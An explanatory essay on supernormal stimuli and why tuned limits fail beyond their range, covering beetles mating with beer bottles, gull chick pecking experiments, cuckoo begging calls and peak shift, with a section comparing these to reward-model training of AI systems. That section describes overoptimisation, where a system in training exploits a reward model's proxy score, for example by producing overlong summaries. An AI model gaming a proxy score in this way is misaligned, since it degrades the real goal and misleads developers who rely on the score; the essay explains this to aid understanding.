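# Supernormal stimuli and why tuned reward limits fail outside their range

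## What are a supernormal stimulus and a tuned reward limit?

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural cue an animal evolved or learned to respond to. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, partly through experiments on gulls. Writers have since applied it to junk food, pornography and suburban lawns. More generally, animals, people and AI systems all have mechanisms that normally end a rewarded activity, but evolution, learning or training fitted them to particular conditions. A cue stronger than any in those conditions may keep the activity going despite them.

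One of the best-known cases involves male jewel beetles and beer bottles. In September 1981, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were looking for insects along the roads near Dongara, Western Australia, where drivers often threw empty beer bottles out of their windows. They found a male beetle gripping a squat brown bottle, which Australians call a stubbie, and trying to mate with it. The beetle held on when they shook the bottle. Three more stubbies lay nearby, two of them with males on them.

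The two then ran a small test, which WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) retells with quotations from their 1983 note. They set four stubbies side by side on open ground, where males flying over could see them. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. One male had stayed on its bottle while ants bit its exposed genitals, and a dead male covered in ants lay about an inch away.

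The males were attracted by the stubbies' appearance, not by beer. The bottles were long dry, and the males did not gather at the neck. Crew reports in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that they also ignored bottles of other shades. Females are golden brown, flightless and larger than males, with small dimples covering their wing cases. The stubbies were golden brown and much larger again, with bumps near the base that caught the light in a similar way. To a male searching from a metre or two up, a stubbie would have looked like a very large female.

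Later observations suggest that males may respond partly to a rough match in colour and texture, with size adding to the attraction. Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, reported that park rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety gear. Plazi's *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879*, an entry in a database of species descriptions, mentions a male photographed on a piece of orange peel, which does not resemble a giant female. Scent also seems unnecessary. Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, pass on a correspondent's view that females perch in foliage and release pheromones, but beer bottles attract males without them.

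Most popular accounts call the beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, but Bellamy and Weir restored the western beetles to their own species, *J. saundersii*, and identified it as the one on the bottles. Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle’s misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, still described the name as debated. WGBH says brewers removed the bumps to save the beetles, but Mitchell reports this only as a rumour. The bottles probably never threatened the species, since most of the bush has no bottles in it.

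### When a cue beats the real thing

An animal usually responds to a few features of an object rather than to the whole. In its evolutionary past, those features reliably accompanied something it needed. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, describes two ways an object can provoke a stronger response than any natural example. One feature can be more intense than usual, or one object can combine several features whose effects add up. In both cases the animal treats the object as an unusually clear example of a type it may not belong to.

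*An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* uses chocolate as its everyday example of a supernormal stimulus. Sugar and fat are each rewarding to taste, and manufacturers have tuned their recipes for the greatest effect. A supernormal stimulus can also arise by accident, as with the stubbie, a beer bottle that male jewel beetles try to mate with. A deliberate search is likely to find stronger stimuli than accident does.

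A stimulus is supernormal only if an animal responds to it more strongly than to the natural one, so neither exaggeration nor a mistaken response is enough. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, class the beetle's behaviour as miscategorisation, and they describe turtles and seabirds that swallow plastic waste because its colour, shape and motion resemble those of prey. A turtle that swallows plastic only as readily as prey has made a mistake, but the plastic is not supernormal. Whether a stimulus gets a stronger response has to be measured, and sometimes the response is weaker. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, expecting the parents to bring more food. Males brought less, and females brought less only when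 the calls came from chicks reared by the cuckoo's more usual hosts.

### Reward, and what ends the pursuit of it

From here on, reward means the signal that makes an animal, person or AI system more likely to repeat what produced it. Cofnas gives the example of a housecat that gets a treat whenever it shakes its owner's hand, and so learns to shake hands when hungry. The learner need not enjoy the reward, and nobody need have meant to teach the lesson. Greggor and colleagues describe fishing crews that broadcast mildly irritating underwater deterrents while predators could still get at the catch. The predators learned to associate the irritation with food, so the deterrent attracted them.

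A reward limit is anything that stops the pursuit of more of a rewarded thing, such as fullness at dinner or the half-hour a parent allows on a tablet. The stopping signal is the measured quantity that triggers the limit, such as stomach volume in the first case and minutes of use in the second. The distinction matters because a limit can work correctly and still never act. If the timer counts minutes in one app and the child has moved to another, the timer still works, but the minutes it counts no longer track what the parent cares about.

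Limits are tuned in the same way as responses. Cofnas points out that the drive to perform a behaviour usually matches how often the chance for it arose in the animal's evolutionary past. A wild cat stalks more often than it pounces, pounces more often than it kills, and kills more often than it eats, because prey can escape at any stage. Each of these behaviours has its own drive, and each drive runs down separately. If a cat is locked in a room and given live mice one after another, with no way for them to escape, it eats several, then kills a few more without eating them, then catches mice and lets them go, and towards the end only stalks. Each limit works, but fullness stops only the eating, so the cat still kills some mice that it no longer needs for food.

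The tuning range is the span of inputs over which evolution, learning or training shaped a response or a limit. A kitchen scale built for loads up to five kilos, for example, can't be relied on to weigh a ten-kilo sack. It is harder to work out where a living thing's range ends. For *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, researchers printed replica snail shells and offered them to a fish that lives in empty shells. The most exaggerated replicas were three standard deviations above the population average, which is extreme but still possible in nature. The most common pattern was a preference still rising at that point. In the wild, the fish can seldom act on such a preference because shells that extreme are so scarce. It may have no internal limit on how extreme a shell it will accept, and may never have needed one while scarcity limited its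 choices. A limit set by scarcity disappears when people learn to manufacture the scarce thing.

A distribution shift is a change in a system's inputs from those it was tuned on. Someone who learned to drive over a dry summer experiences one on the first icy morning. Evolutionary mismatch is narrower. Cofnas defines it as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect for which natural selection favoured it, or makes the trait worse at producing that effect. Mismatch isn't always harmful. Mice that live where there are no cats are better off, even though their escape behaviour no longer serves its function.

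The last term is proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for understanding. Some marine bacteria need water low in oxygen, which lies below the surface, and they find it by using tiny internal magnets to follow the pull towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere that pull also points downwards, so following it works. If a northern bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere, the same pull leads it up into the oxygen. The pull can be of ordinary strength, but its relation to what the bacterium needs has changed. A proxy can therefore fail without a supernormal stimulus, and anyone who blames exaggeration for a failure first has to rule out a change of this kind.

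### Preferring is one thing, not stopping is another

Discussions of supernormal stimuli often fail to distinguish two claims. The first is that animals and people choose the exaggerated option when given a choice. The second is that once they start on it, they don't stop where they otherwise would. Someone who always picks cheesecake over an apple but eats only one slice has a strong preference and a working limit. Someone else may finish a large bag of crisps without liking crisps more than other food. Sweet and fatty foods are the standard human example of supernormal stimuli, but people may overeat them more because of how the body controls appetite than because of any extra attraction.

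The two claims also need different experiments. To test preference, a researcher puts two things side by side and records which one the subject takes. To test stopping, the researcher offers an unlimited supply of one thing, measures how much the subject takes before it stops, and compares that with how much it takes of an ordinary version.

The beetles are better evidence about preference. Males came to brown stubbies and passed over bottles of other colours, which shows fairly directly what they were choosing by. But the test included four bottles and no live female, so we can only infer that a stubbie attracts males more strongly than a female does, as the definition strictly requires.

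The test did not compare how long males stay on glass with how long they stay on a real female, although their refusal to leave does look like a failure to stop. Whatever normally ends a mating, presumably insemination or some movement by the female, could not happen on glass, so the beetle's limit may never have received its signal. That would be a different fault from a limit that receives its signal but is overpowered, and it would need a different repair.

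### Training by reward

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots usually train a large network to predict text, then train it further by reward. The system produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make higher-scoring kinds of output more likely. This process repeats very many times. The reward is just a number in the calculation, and the method works whether or not the system wants anything.

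For some tasks the score can come from a direct check, such as whether a program passes its tests. No such check exists for whether an answer is helpful or a summary is clear, and people cannot read and grade every output. So developers train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for the graders. People look at pairs of outputs and say which they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. In the most common version, if the scores of outputs A and B are *r*(A) and *r*(B), the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

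1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

When the scores are equal, the chance is one half, and it rises towards one as A's lead grows. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred to every score would change none of the predictions. The formula also sets no maximum score and no score that counts as good enough.

Suppose the raters compared summaries of between fifty and a hundred words and tended to prefer the fuller ones. The reward model may learn that length is good, which is roughly right within that range. But training keeps pushing the system towards higher scores, and it may end up writing thousand-word summaries. The reward model scores these very highly, although no rater ever compared summaries that long. The training itself causes this distribution shift. Researchers call it overoptimisation when pushing up a proxy, such as the reward model's score, makes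 results on the real goal worse.

A reward cap is a designer's attempt to specify how much reward is enough. In its simplest form, every score above a ceiling counts as equal to the ceiling, so the system gains nothing from going higher. A designer might also use a cap to keep one easily raised objective from outweighing the others. Caps can apply to a single step, a whole episode or one objective among several.

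### The comparison as a claim to test

The table sets a chatbot in training beside three more familiar cases.

| | Cue | Response | Stopping signal | Tuning range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull chick | The parent's bill and its markings | Pecking to be fed | Fullness after feeding | Bills of adult gulls |
| Eater | Taste and texture of food | Eating | Stomach volume, among others | Foods common before industrial processing |
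| Viewer | The next recommended video | Watching on | Minutes watched, or the end of a programme | Media that came in finite pieces |
| AI system in training | Features of an output that the reward model scores highly | Producing more outputs with those features | The score reaching a cap, if there is one | Outputs that human raters compared |

The claim is that the same failure occurs in every row. Once the cue is stronger than anything in the tuning range, the response keeps rising while the stopping signal lags, so the limit acts late or never. Either part of this claim could be false. Outside the tuning range, responses might level off or decline, as the swallows' feeding did. Or limits might hold, and the trouble might come from a proxy that pointed the wrong way from the start, as with the displaced bacteria.

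The fourth row fits less well than the others because a chick both judges the bill and pecks at it, while in AI training separate networks do the judging and the acting. The reward model responds too strongly to an exaggerated cue. The system in training produces the exaggeration, so it is more like the chocolate manufacturer than the person eating the chocolate.

The stopping signals also differ. Stomach volume is separate from taste, so a food can be delicious and still take up little room. A simple reward cap is triggered by the score itself, so a very high score always triggers it. If such a cap fails, the more likely reason is that the score reached the ceiling before the work was any good.

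## What did the animal experiments find?

The best-known experiment on supernormal stimuli used herring gull chicks. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half, and newly hatched chicks peck at the patch to make the parent bring up food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published tests in which they showed chicks a series of slightly altered model heads and counted the pecks. Some models with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal head did. The model that drew the most pecks was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, and it barely resembled a head.

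Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on the difference, so a later repeat gives better numbers. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, studied a close relative of the herring gull on the island of Flat Holm. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so none had seen a parent, and showed them the models one at a time. A flat card head drew an average of 17.1 pecks in 30 seconds, and the banded rod drew 21.7, about a quarter more. A card model of the head's underside did no better than the side view, which counts against Tinbergen and Perdeck's idea that the rod looks like a bill seen from below.

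Ross-Smith then gave 22 other chicks the same card head with one feature of the rod added at a time. She also gave them the plain head and the rod.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain card head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Banded red rod | 20.9 |

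The four gains over the plain head add up to about 11 pecks, and the rod, which has all four features, gained 10.5. So the features' effects seem to add together, with the stripes and the colour accounting for nearly all of the gain and the rod's odd shape for almost none.

In a further test, Ross-Smith gave another 22 chicks the plain head, the rod, and models that each had three of the rod's four features. The rod drew 22.0 pecks and the plain head 20.1, too small a gap to rule out chance. Across her three tests the rod's score hardly changed, while the plain head's ranged from 10.4 to 20.1. The size of the supernormal effect therefore depended mostly on how often chicks pecked the plain head in each test.

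One possible reason is carry-over. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, warned that an animal stays excited for some minutes after seeing a strong model, so it responds more to a weak model shown next than it otherwise would. In Ross-Smith's last test, every model except the plain head was heavily exaggerated. But she left fairly long breaks between trials, and chicks that were keener to peck would produce the same pattern.

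The chicks may have seen the rod as food rather than as a parent's bill. Ross-Smith cites an earlier study whose researchers concluded this because gull chicks gave peeping calls to realistic heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods. If they were right, the rod still drew more pecks than the bill, but it was less clearly an exaggerated version of the bill.

### More is not always stronger

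*Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* found that natural variation in the size of the spot strongly affected how intensely chicks begged. But the gull experiments don't show that making a stimulus bigger or brighter always strengthens the response.

Ross-Smith tried rods of seven widths on 54 chicks. The thinnest, at 1 mm, drew 13.3 pecks in 30 seconds. The rate peaked at 18.6 for rods of 3 and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. A chick can presumably see a 12 mm rod at least as well as a 3 mm one, so poor eyesight probably doesn't explain the decline. Stripes also worked best at a middle width, around 2 to 3 mm.

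Making a red light brighter had no clear effect on how strongly gull chicks preferred it. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson (1970) placed chicks, most of them herring gulls, in a small arena with two lit panels and recorded which one they approached. In the first experiment, the chicks preferred red to green in 81 per cent of trials at the brightest red and 69 per cent at the dimmest. This difference was well within chance, although the brightest red was ten times as intense as the dimmest. A second experiment also found no clear effect of intensity for red. The chicks' response to green and white light did depend on intensity, and green attracted them least at middling levels.

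The long, thin bill did not draw extra pecks in every species either. For *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), Hailman held card models in front of nine laughing gull chicks for a minute each. The long, thin bill drew 20.7 pecks and the normal one 26.8, and with so few chicks the difference could have been chance. Hailman reports that black-headed gull chicks also pecked such a bill no more than a normal one. Ross-Smith, however, lists his own later work among studies that did find supernormal pecking in laughing gulls, so the species may respond to some other exaggerated feature.

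Arctic terns provide a neater case. Their bills are plain red in the breeding season and have black tips in winter. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that chicks pecked less at a plain red model than at one with a black tip, even though parents have plain red bills when they feed chicks. Adding a contrasting spot to a bill generally increased pecking. The black-tipped bill is no more intense than the plain red one, and terns grow it every winter, when chicks don't need it.

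### The black patch

Textbooks often pair the rod with an older experiment in which Tinbergen presented herring gull chicks with model heads that had patches of different colours. His original data, published in a Dutch journal in 1948, showed more pecks at a black patch than at a red one, although the usual account is that the chicks pecked most at red.

Tinbergen soon blamed his method, deciding that the chicks had lost interest in the red-patched model because he had shown it much more often than the others. According to Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he then compared red and black alone, showing each equally often, and the chicks preferred red. He used that result to correct the original figures for the other colours. He explained this at first, but didn't mention the correction in his later books *The Study of Instinct* (1951) and *The Herring Gull's World* (1953), so readers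 took adjusted numbers for observed ones.

Sixty years later, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) returned to the question in *Tinbergen revisited*. They built replicas of the original models and ran two experiments. In the first, they copied the original procedure, including the extra showings of red, and red again did not come first. In the second, they showed every model equally often, which is how Tinbergen later described his experiment, though he never ran it that way. This time red came first, and the other models stayed in the same order.

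So Tinbergen's guess was right, and the evidence still supports a preference for red. But his published figures aren't independent evidence for it, because he had adjusted them to fit a conclusion he drew from a different test. An earlier experiment by Friedrich Goethe, which Tinbergen describes in his 1948 review, also supports the preference, though it didn't test black. Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its red patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other.

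The correction does not affect the rod experiment, which was separate. The colour test also did not test exaggeration, since a red patch is the natural cue. But both experiments counted pecks at one model after another, so both could have the same error. Anyone comparing a rod with a head has to show them equally often and vary the order, as Ross-Smith did.

### Picking one and responding more

Showing chicks one model at a time measures how often they peck at it, while showing two together measures which they choose, and these methods can give very different impressions of the same preference. When Ross-Smith gave ten chicks a card with two red arms, one with three white stripes and one plain, they pecked the striped arm 16.3 times and the plain arm 1.4 times. When she showed chicks a head with a long, thin, red bill but no stripes, they pecked it 14.1 times, compared with 22.0 for the striped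 rod. The two comparisons are close but not identical. The striped arm got more than ten times as many pecks as the plain one when chicks had a choice, but the stripeless model shown alone still got almost two-thirds as many as the striped rod. A chick that has to choose will pick the better option nearly every time, even if it would have readily pecked at the worse one shown alone.

A choice test can also miss a real difference. Male grayling butterflies have scent organs on their wings that help bring a female to mate. Tinbergen describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues removed these organs from some males, then put females with both normal and scentless males. The females mated equally often with each kind, but the researchers saw that a normal male would excite a female and a scentless one would then mate with her. When they tested each kind separately, the scentless males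 did markedly worse, though the number of tests was small.

The egg experiments let birds choose between eggs. Gulls and many other ground-nesting birds roll stray eggs back into the nest, so researchers can place dummies outside it and see which one the bird retrieves. In the 1950s and 1960s Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen's, used this method at a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about two hundred fake eggs that he decorated with different patterns, as well as glass, square and giant ones. He and his colleague Rudolf Drent published a long account of the work in 1982, which Ross-Smith cites for supernormal responses to egg size and colour. She cites Tinbergen's 1951 book for the same effect in oystercatchers and greylag geese. In the most famous example, an oystercatcher leaves its own egg and tries to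 sit on a much larger dummy.

A bird that always chooses a giant egg over its own may prefer it only slightly, because the choice shows which egg the bird prefers but not by how much. The choice also doesn't show a failure to stop, because sitting on an egg doesn't satiate a bird and incubation normally lasts for weeks whatever the egg's size.

The egg experiments show that one exaggerated cue can conflict with another. Tinbergen found that herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white dummy eggs equally, but pecked at red ones and threw them out of the nest. Offered a red egg of normal size and shape, a gull kept starting to sit down and then breaking off to peck. If it managed to sit for a few seconds, it settled, because it was then responding to the feel of the egg beneath it and no longer to the colour.

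A female silver-washed fritillary butterfly shows flashes of orange as she beats her wings, and passing males chase her. In 1958 the zoologist Dietrich Magnus reported that males were more strongly attracted to dummies that flashed faster than a real female's wings do. The attraction rose with flash speed until the flashes came too fast for a butterfly's eye to separate and blurred together. The experiment didn't measure how long a male would keep up a chase.

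The male fritillary's response to flashing comes closest to the simple picture in which a response keeps rising beyond anything found in nature. It stopped rising because the eye couldn't follow faster flashing, not because the male preferred a slower rate. The gull chicks' response to width began to fall much earlier, at widths they could still see. A response can therefore stop rising because the senses reach their limit or because the preference itself has a peak, and experimenters have to determine which is true for each cue.

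### The cuckoo's call

Cuckoos exploit responses of this kind in the wild. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick pushes out the host's eggs and young. It grows much larger than a host chick and needs about as much food from its foster parents as a whole brood would.

Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble studied how a cuckoo chick gets so much food from reed warblers. In 1998 they reported that one cuckoo's begging calls affect the parents as strongly as the calls of an entire warbler brood. In a 1999 paper in *Nature*, they explained why the calls need to be so intense. Warbler parents judge how much food to bring from both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, and its rapid calling makes up for the missing ones. The researchers measured response rate, the rate at which parents brought food.

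The cuckoo's call is clearly supernormal compared with a single warbler chick's, but not compared with a brood's, and the parents work about as hard as they would for a full nest of their own. Their limit on feeding may also be working normally. Begging generally reflects how hungry a chick is, so parents can ease off when it dies down, and a cuckoo that calls like a brood needs as much food as one. The parents' main error is feeding a chick that isn't theirs. In that respect they resemble the bacteria that follow a magnetic pull of normal strength in the wrong hemisphere.

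The call's effect extends beyond the cuckoo's usual hosts, but not to every bird. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, the 2025 study in which barn swallows fed their young less, also reviews earlier playback experiments in which birds increased their feeding. Red-winged blackbirds made more feeding trips in response to cuckoo calls than to the calls of brown-headed cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests. House wrens and great tits brought more food when they heard shiny cowbird chicks, although great tits are not hosts of that species.

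For the swallows, the researchers fixed a speaker near each nest and counted feeding visits each hour, so this too was a test of response rate. They worked in north-eastern China over three summers, using up to 48 nests in a single year. They left the speaker silent for the first hour, then played swallow or cuckoo calls for an hour at a time, in random order. Cuckoos very rarely lay in swallow nests there, and an earlier survey of 349 nests had found no cuckoo eggs or chicks.

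The drop in feeding by males is hard to dismiss because it appeared in comparison with both silence and swallow calls. But each comparison has a weakness. The silent hour always came first, so the birds may have changed for other reasons before the calls began, although the analysis accounted for playback order. The cuckoo calls were three to six decibels quieter than the swallow calls. The researchers also used only one chick, about twenty days old, for the calls of a cuckoo reared by swallows, and they recorded it on a phone.

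A bigger problem is that recordings of the swallows' own young did not reliably change feeding either. Females fed at about the same rate whether they heard these recordings or silence. Males showed a difference when the researchers pooled all three years, but not when they analysed the last year separately from the first two. If the calls of hungry swallow chicks don't raise feeding in this set-up, the failure of cuckoo calls to raise it is weak evidence that cuckoo calls can't work on swallows. The study is better evidence that an exaggerated call can put off a bird it doesn't suit.

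### Did any animal fail to stop?

Almost none of these experiments could have detected a failure to stop. Ross-Smith's trials lasted half a minute and Hailman's a minute, and the egg and panel tests ended once the animal had chosen. The swallow playback ran longest. The parents fed less even though the recorded begging continued however much food they brought, whereas a fed chick's would have died down.

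The closest thing to a test of whether chicks stop responding is the error that spoiled Tinbergen's colour experiment. Ten Cate and colleagues found that extra showings of the red-patched model disproportionately reduced the chicks' interest in it, even though red was the colour they liked best. Tinbergen and Perdeck had noticed a similar decline when they showed models repeatedly. Ross-Smith saw pecking fall off by the third model, although each one was new to the chick, and she suspected that the chicks were getting used to the test box. But the red-patched head imitated a normal parent, and nobody compared how quickly chicks tire of the rod with how quickly they tire of a head.

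Chicks also peck less when they are full, which is different from getting bored. Hailman mentions work on black-headed gulls showing that a recent feed reduces pecking. But a cardboard bill or a painted rod never delivers food, so pecking at one doesn't make a chick any fuller. Similarly, a male beetle on a bottle may never get whatever signal normally ends a mating.

Some behaviour has another kind of check, because each step needs its own cue. Tinbergen describes a digger wasp that hunts honeybees. It hovers beside almost any moving object of about the right size, even a stick on a thread, but grabs the object only if it smells of bee. The wasp won't sting a stick that smells of bee, probably because the stick doesn't feel like one, and making the stick look more attractive wouldn't change that. A supernormal stimulus can have much more effect on a response such as pecking, where the same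 cue can trigger the same action again and again.

To test when gull chicks stop pecking, a researcher would have to let them eat. Each chick could take as much food as it wanted, one group from a banded rod and the other from an ordinary model head, and the researcher would record how much each had eaten when it stopped. If the rod only makes chicks beg faster, both groups should eat about the same amount, but the rod group should stop sooner.

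## Why does a response keep rising beyond the range it was tuned on?

An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds, usually less strongly, to others like it. Psychologists call this generalisation, and the curve showing how the strength of the response changes as the stimulus is varied in steps is a generalisation gradient. A supernormal stimulus is one for which this curve is higher than it is for the natural or familiar stimulus. Whether exaggerating a stimulus strengthens the response therefore depends on the shape of the curve outside the tuning range, where neither evolution nor training could have corrected it.

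Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence on animals from insects to humans and found two main shapes of response gradient. The shape depends on what the experimenter changes. Raising the pitch of a tone shifts stimulation from some cells in the ear to others without adding much to the total. Changes like this produce a bell-shaped gradient that peaks close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to that stimulus. Making the tone louder adds stimulation. Gradients for intensity are often monotonic, meaning that they only rise or only fall, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one.

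An earlier paper by Ghirlanda and Enquist, *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, includes an example of each. In 1960 Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for responding during a 1,000-hertz tone but not during silence. When tested with higher and lower tones, the pigeons responded less the further the pitch was from 1,000 hertz, until they responded no more than they did to silence. In 1975 Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained rats with noise at 78 and 87 decibels and rewarded responses to only one of the two. Rats rewarded at 87 responded more as the noise got louder, while those rewarded at 78 responded more as it got quieter. The direction of the rise therefore depended on which noise had gone unrewarded, and for the second group the exaggerated cue was a faint noise.

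### Spence's two curves

When an animal is rewarded for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one, it often responds most strongly to a stimulus beside the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. This effect is called peak shift. The psychologist Kenneth Spence published the best-known explanation in 1937. In his theory, reward produces a tendency to respond, called excitation, and non-reward produces a tendency to hold back, called inhibition. Each tendency follows a bell-shaped curve centred on the stimulus that produced it, and the animal's response is excitation minus inhibition.

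Suppose the rewarded stimulus is at 5 on some scale and the unrewarded one at 3, and inhibition is 60 per cent as strong as excitation. The response to a stimulus at *x* is then

e^(−(*x* − 5)²/8) − 0.6 × e^(−(*x* − 3)²/8)

| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 5 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
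| 7 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Between 5 and 6, excitation drops by 0.12 but inhibition drops by 0.17, so the response goes up. It peaks at about 0.70, near 5.7. By 7, inhibition can't fall much further but excitation is falling fast, so the response is weaker than at the rewarded value. The response is stronger at 6 than at 5 even if the animal has never met a stimulus at 6 and a 6 is no better for it than a 5.

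If the unrewarded stimulus moves up to 4, the peak moves out to about 5.8, and if it moves down to 1, the peak comes back to about 5.3. Hanson found this pattern in pigeons in 1959. The rewarded light was always 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, and the peak shifted further from it when the unrewarded colour was closer to it. Pigeons trained without an unrewarded colour showed no shift.

### Peak shift in the wild

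Psychologists have mostly studied peak shift in trained animals, while ethologists have studied supernormal stimuli in animals behaving naturally. Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between the two. In both cases, a stimulus that calls for a response interferes with a similar one that doesn't, and it seems to make little difference whether learning or evolution set up the contrast.

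Ringed plovers nest on brownish-grey sand or gravel and lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles. In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus found that plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white. If the sand counts as the unrewarded stimulus, the dummy differs from it in the same way as a real egg does, but by more. Learned preferences can shift in a similar way. A young male zebra finch learns from his parents what each sex looks like, and he later prefers females whose beak colour is further from his father's than his mother's was.

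Hanson chose his unrewarded colour, but a biologist has to guess the plover's. With enough freedom to choose the background, the biologist could make almost any preferred dummy look like a peak shift. Ghirlanda and Enquist call their reading of the plover experiment provisional because the experimenters tested no other dummies. They propose a test. If their reading is right, plovers should prefer a normal egg to a plain one the colour of the nest, and the plain one to a dark egg with light speckles.

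### Why intensity is different

Spence's theory cannot explain a gradient that keeps rising, because the difference between its two bell-shaped curves always comes back down. *Intensity generalisation* (Ghirlanda, 2002) describes a wider problem for any theory based on similarity. Making a familiar tone louder can strengthen the response, but such a theory predicts that any change will weaken it, because nothing resembles the tone more closely than the tone itself.

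The model in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* instead starts from the sense organs, describing a stimulus as a list of how active each receptor cell is, from 0 to 1. To measure how much two stimuli overlap, one multiplies their activities cell by cell and adds up the results.

Suppose a familiar stimulus drives two cells at 0.4 and 0.3. Its overlap with itself is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.25. A version twice as intense drives the cells at 0.8 and 0.6, and its overlap with the familiar stimulus is 0.50. Swapping the original activities, to 0.3 and 0.4, changes the pattern but not the intensity, and the overlap drops to 0.24. So overlap can keep growing as a stimulus gets more intense, but at constant intensity it is greatest for the familiar pattern.

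For an animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, the model takes a new stimulus's overlap with the rewarded stimulus and subtracts its overlap with the unrewarded one. The difference ranks new stimuli by how strongly the animal should respond, but doesn't give the actual response rate. If receptor activity changes steadily from the unrewarded stimulus to the rewarded one and continues in the same direction beyond it, the difference keeps rising until the cells reach the limits of their activity, much as the male fritillary's response stopped rising when the flashes became too fast for his eye.

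The model doesn't fit all the evidence. Lines at different tilts overlap only near their centres, yet tilt gives the same bell-shaped gradients as colour or pitch. People also don't always show the mirror-image result that the rats did. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* (2023) had people rate how strongly they expected an unpleasant event at each of eleven intensities. When the safe cue was at one end of the series, expectation peaked at the opposite end, beyond the cue that had signalled danger. When the safe cue was at the other end, expectation peaked at the danger cue itself. The model predicts a shift in both cases. However, the two groups had only 27 and 19 people, and people can reason about such a series as well as react to it.

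### Errors that natural selection never punished

Staddon (1975) proposed in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that when errors in one direction are harmful and the other extreme never occurs, selection leaves the response to that extreme unconstrained. For example, an oystercatcher that sat on small pebbles instead of its eggs would lose its brood, but oystercatchers don't find giant eggs in their nests. A bird that favoured larger objects would therefore do as well as one that favoured exactly the right size.

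This explains why nothing pushes the response down outside the natural range, but not why it goes up. An unconstrained response could just as easily level off or fall. A rise requires another mechanism, such as overlap in the sense organs. If a bird tells eggs from pebbles by responding more to larger things, it will respond even more to a giant egg, and selection won't have removed the extra response because eggs that large don't occur in nature. By the same reasoning, selection should produce a response that peaks between the extremes when both occur in nature and responding to either reduces fitness.

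Models of asymmetric selection suggest that unequal fitness costs alone may not lead to exaggeration. The models address sexual ornaments such as long tails, because exaggerated ornaments are far more common in nature than reduced ones. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* starts from R. A. Fisher's theory, in which a female preference and a male ornament evolve together and each drives the other further. Even when preferring small ornaments was made costlier for females, ornaments could still run away towards smallness as well as largeness. A difference in the ornaments' costs to males did not provide a general explanation either. The more promising asymmetry was that larger ornaments make more effective signals.

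*The Handicap Process Favors Exaggerated, Rather Than Reduced, Sexual Ornaments* considers ornaments that reveal a male's physical condition. If condition affects large ornaments more than small ones, evolution can settle on either an enlarged or a reduced ornament. The enlarged one is further from the size that natural selection alone would favour.

Both models concern how the signal evolves, whereas Staddon's argument concerns the animal responding to it. The result about effective signals also assumes that animals react more strongly to larger ornaments. If they do, ornaments will tend to grow, but the models don't explain why animals react this way.

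### Where the rise ends

A response may seem to rise without limit only because the experimenter didn't test a wide enough range. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a preference open-ended if it doesn't decrease within the interval considered. A preference that is open-ended in one test can therefore show a peak in a wider one.

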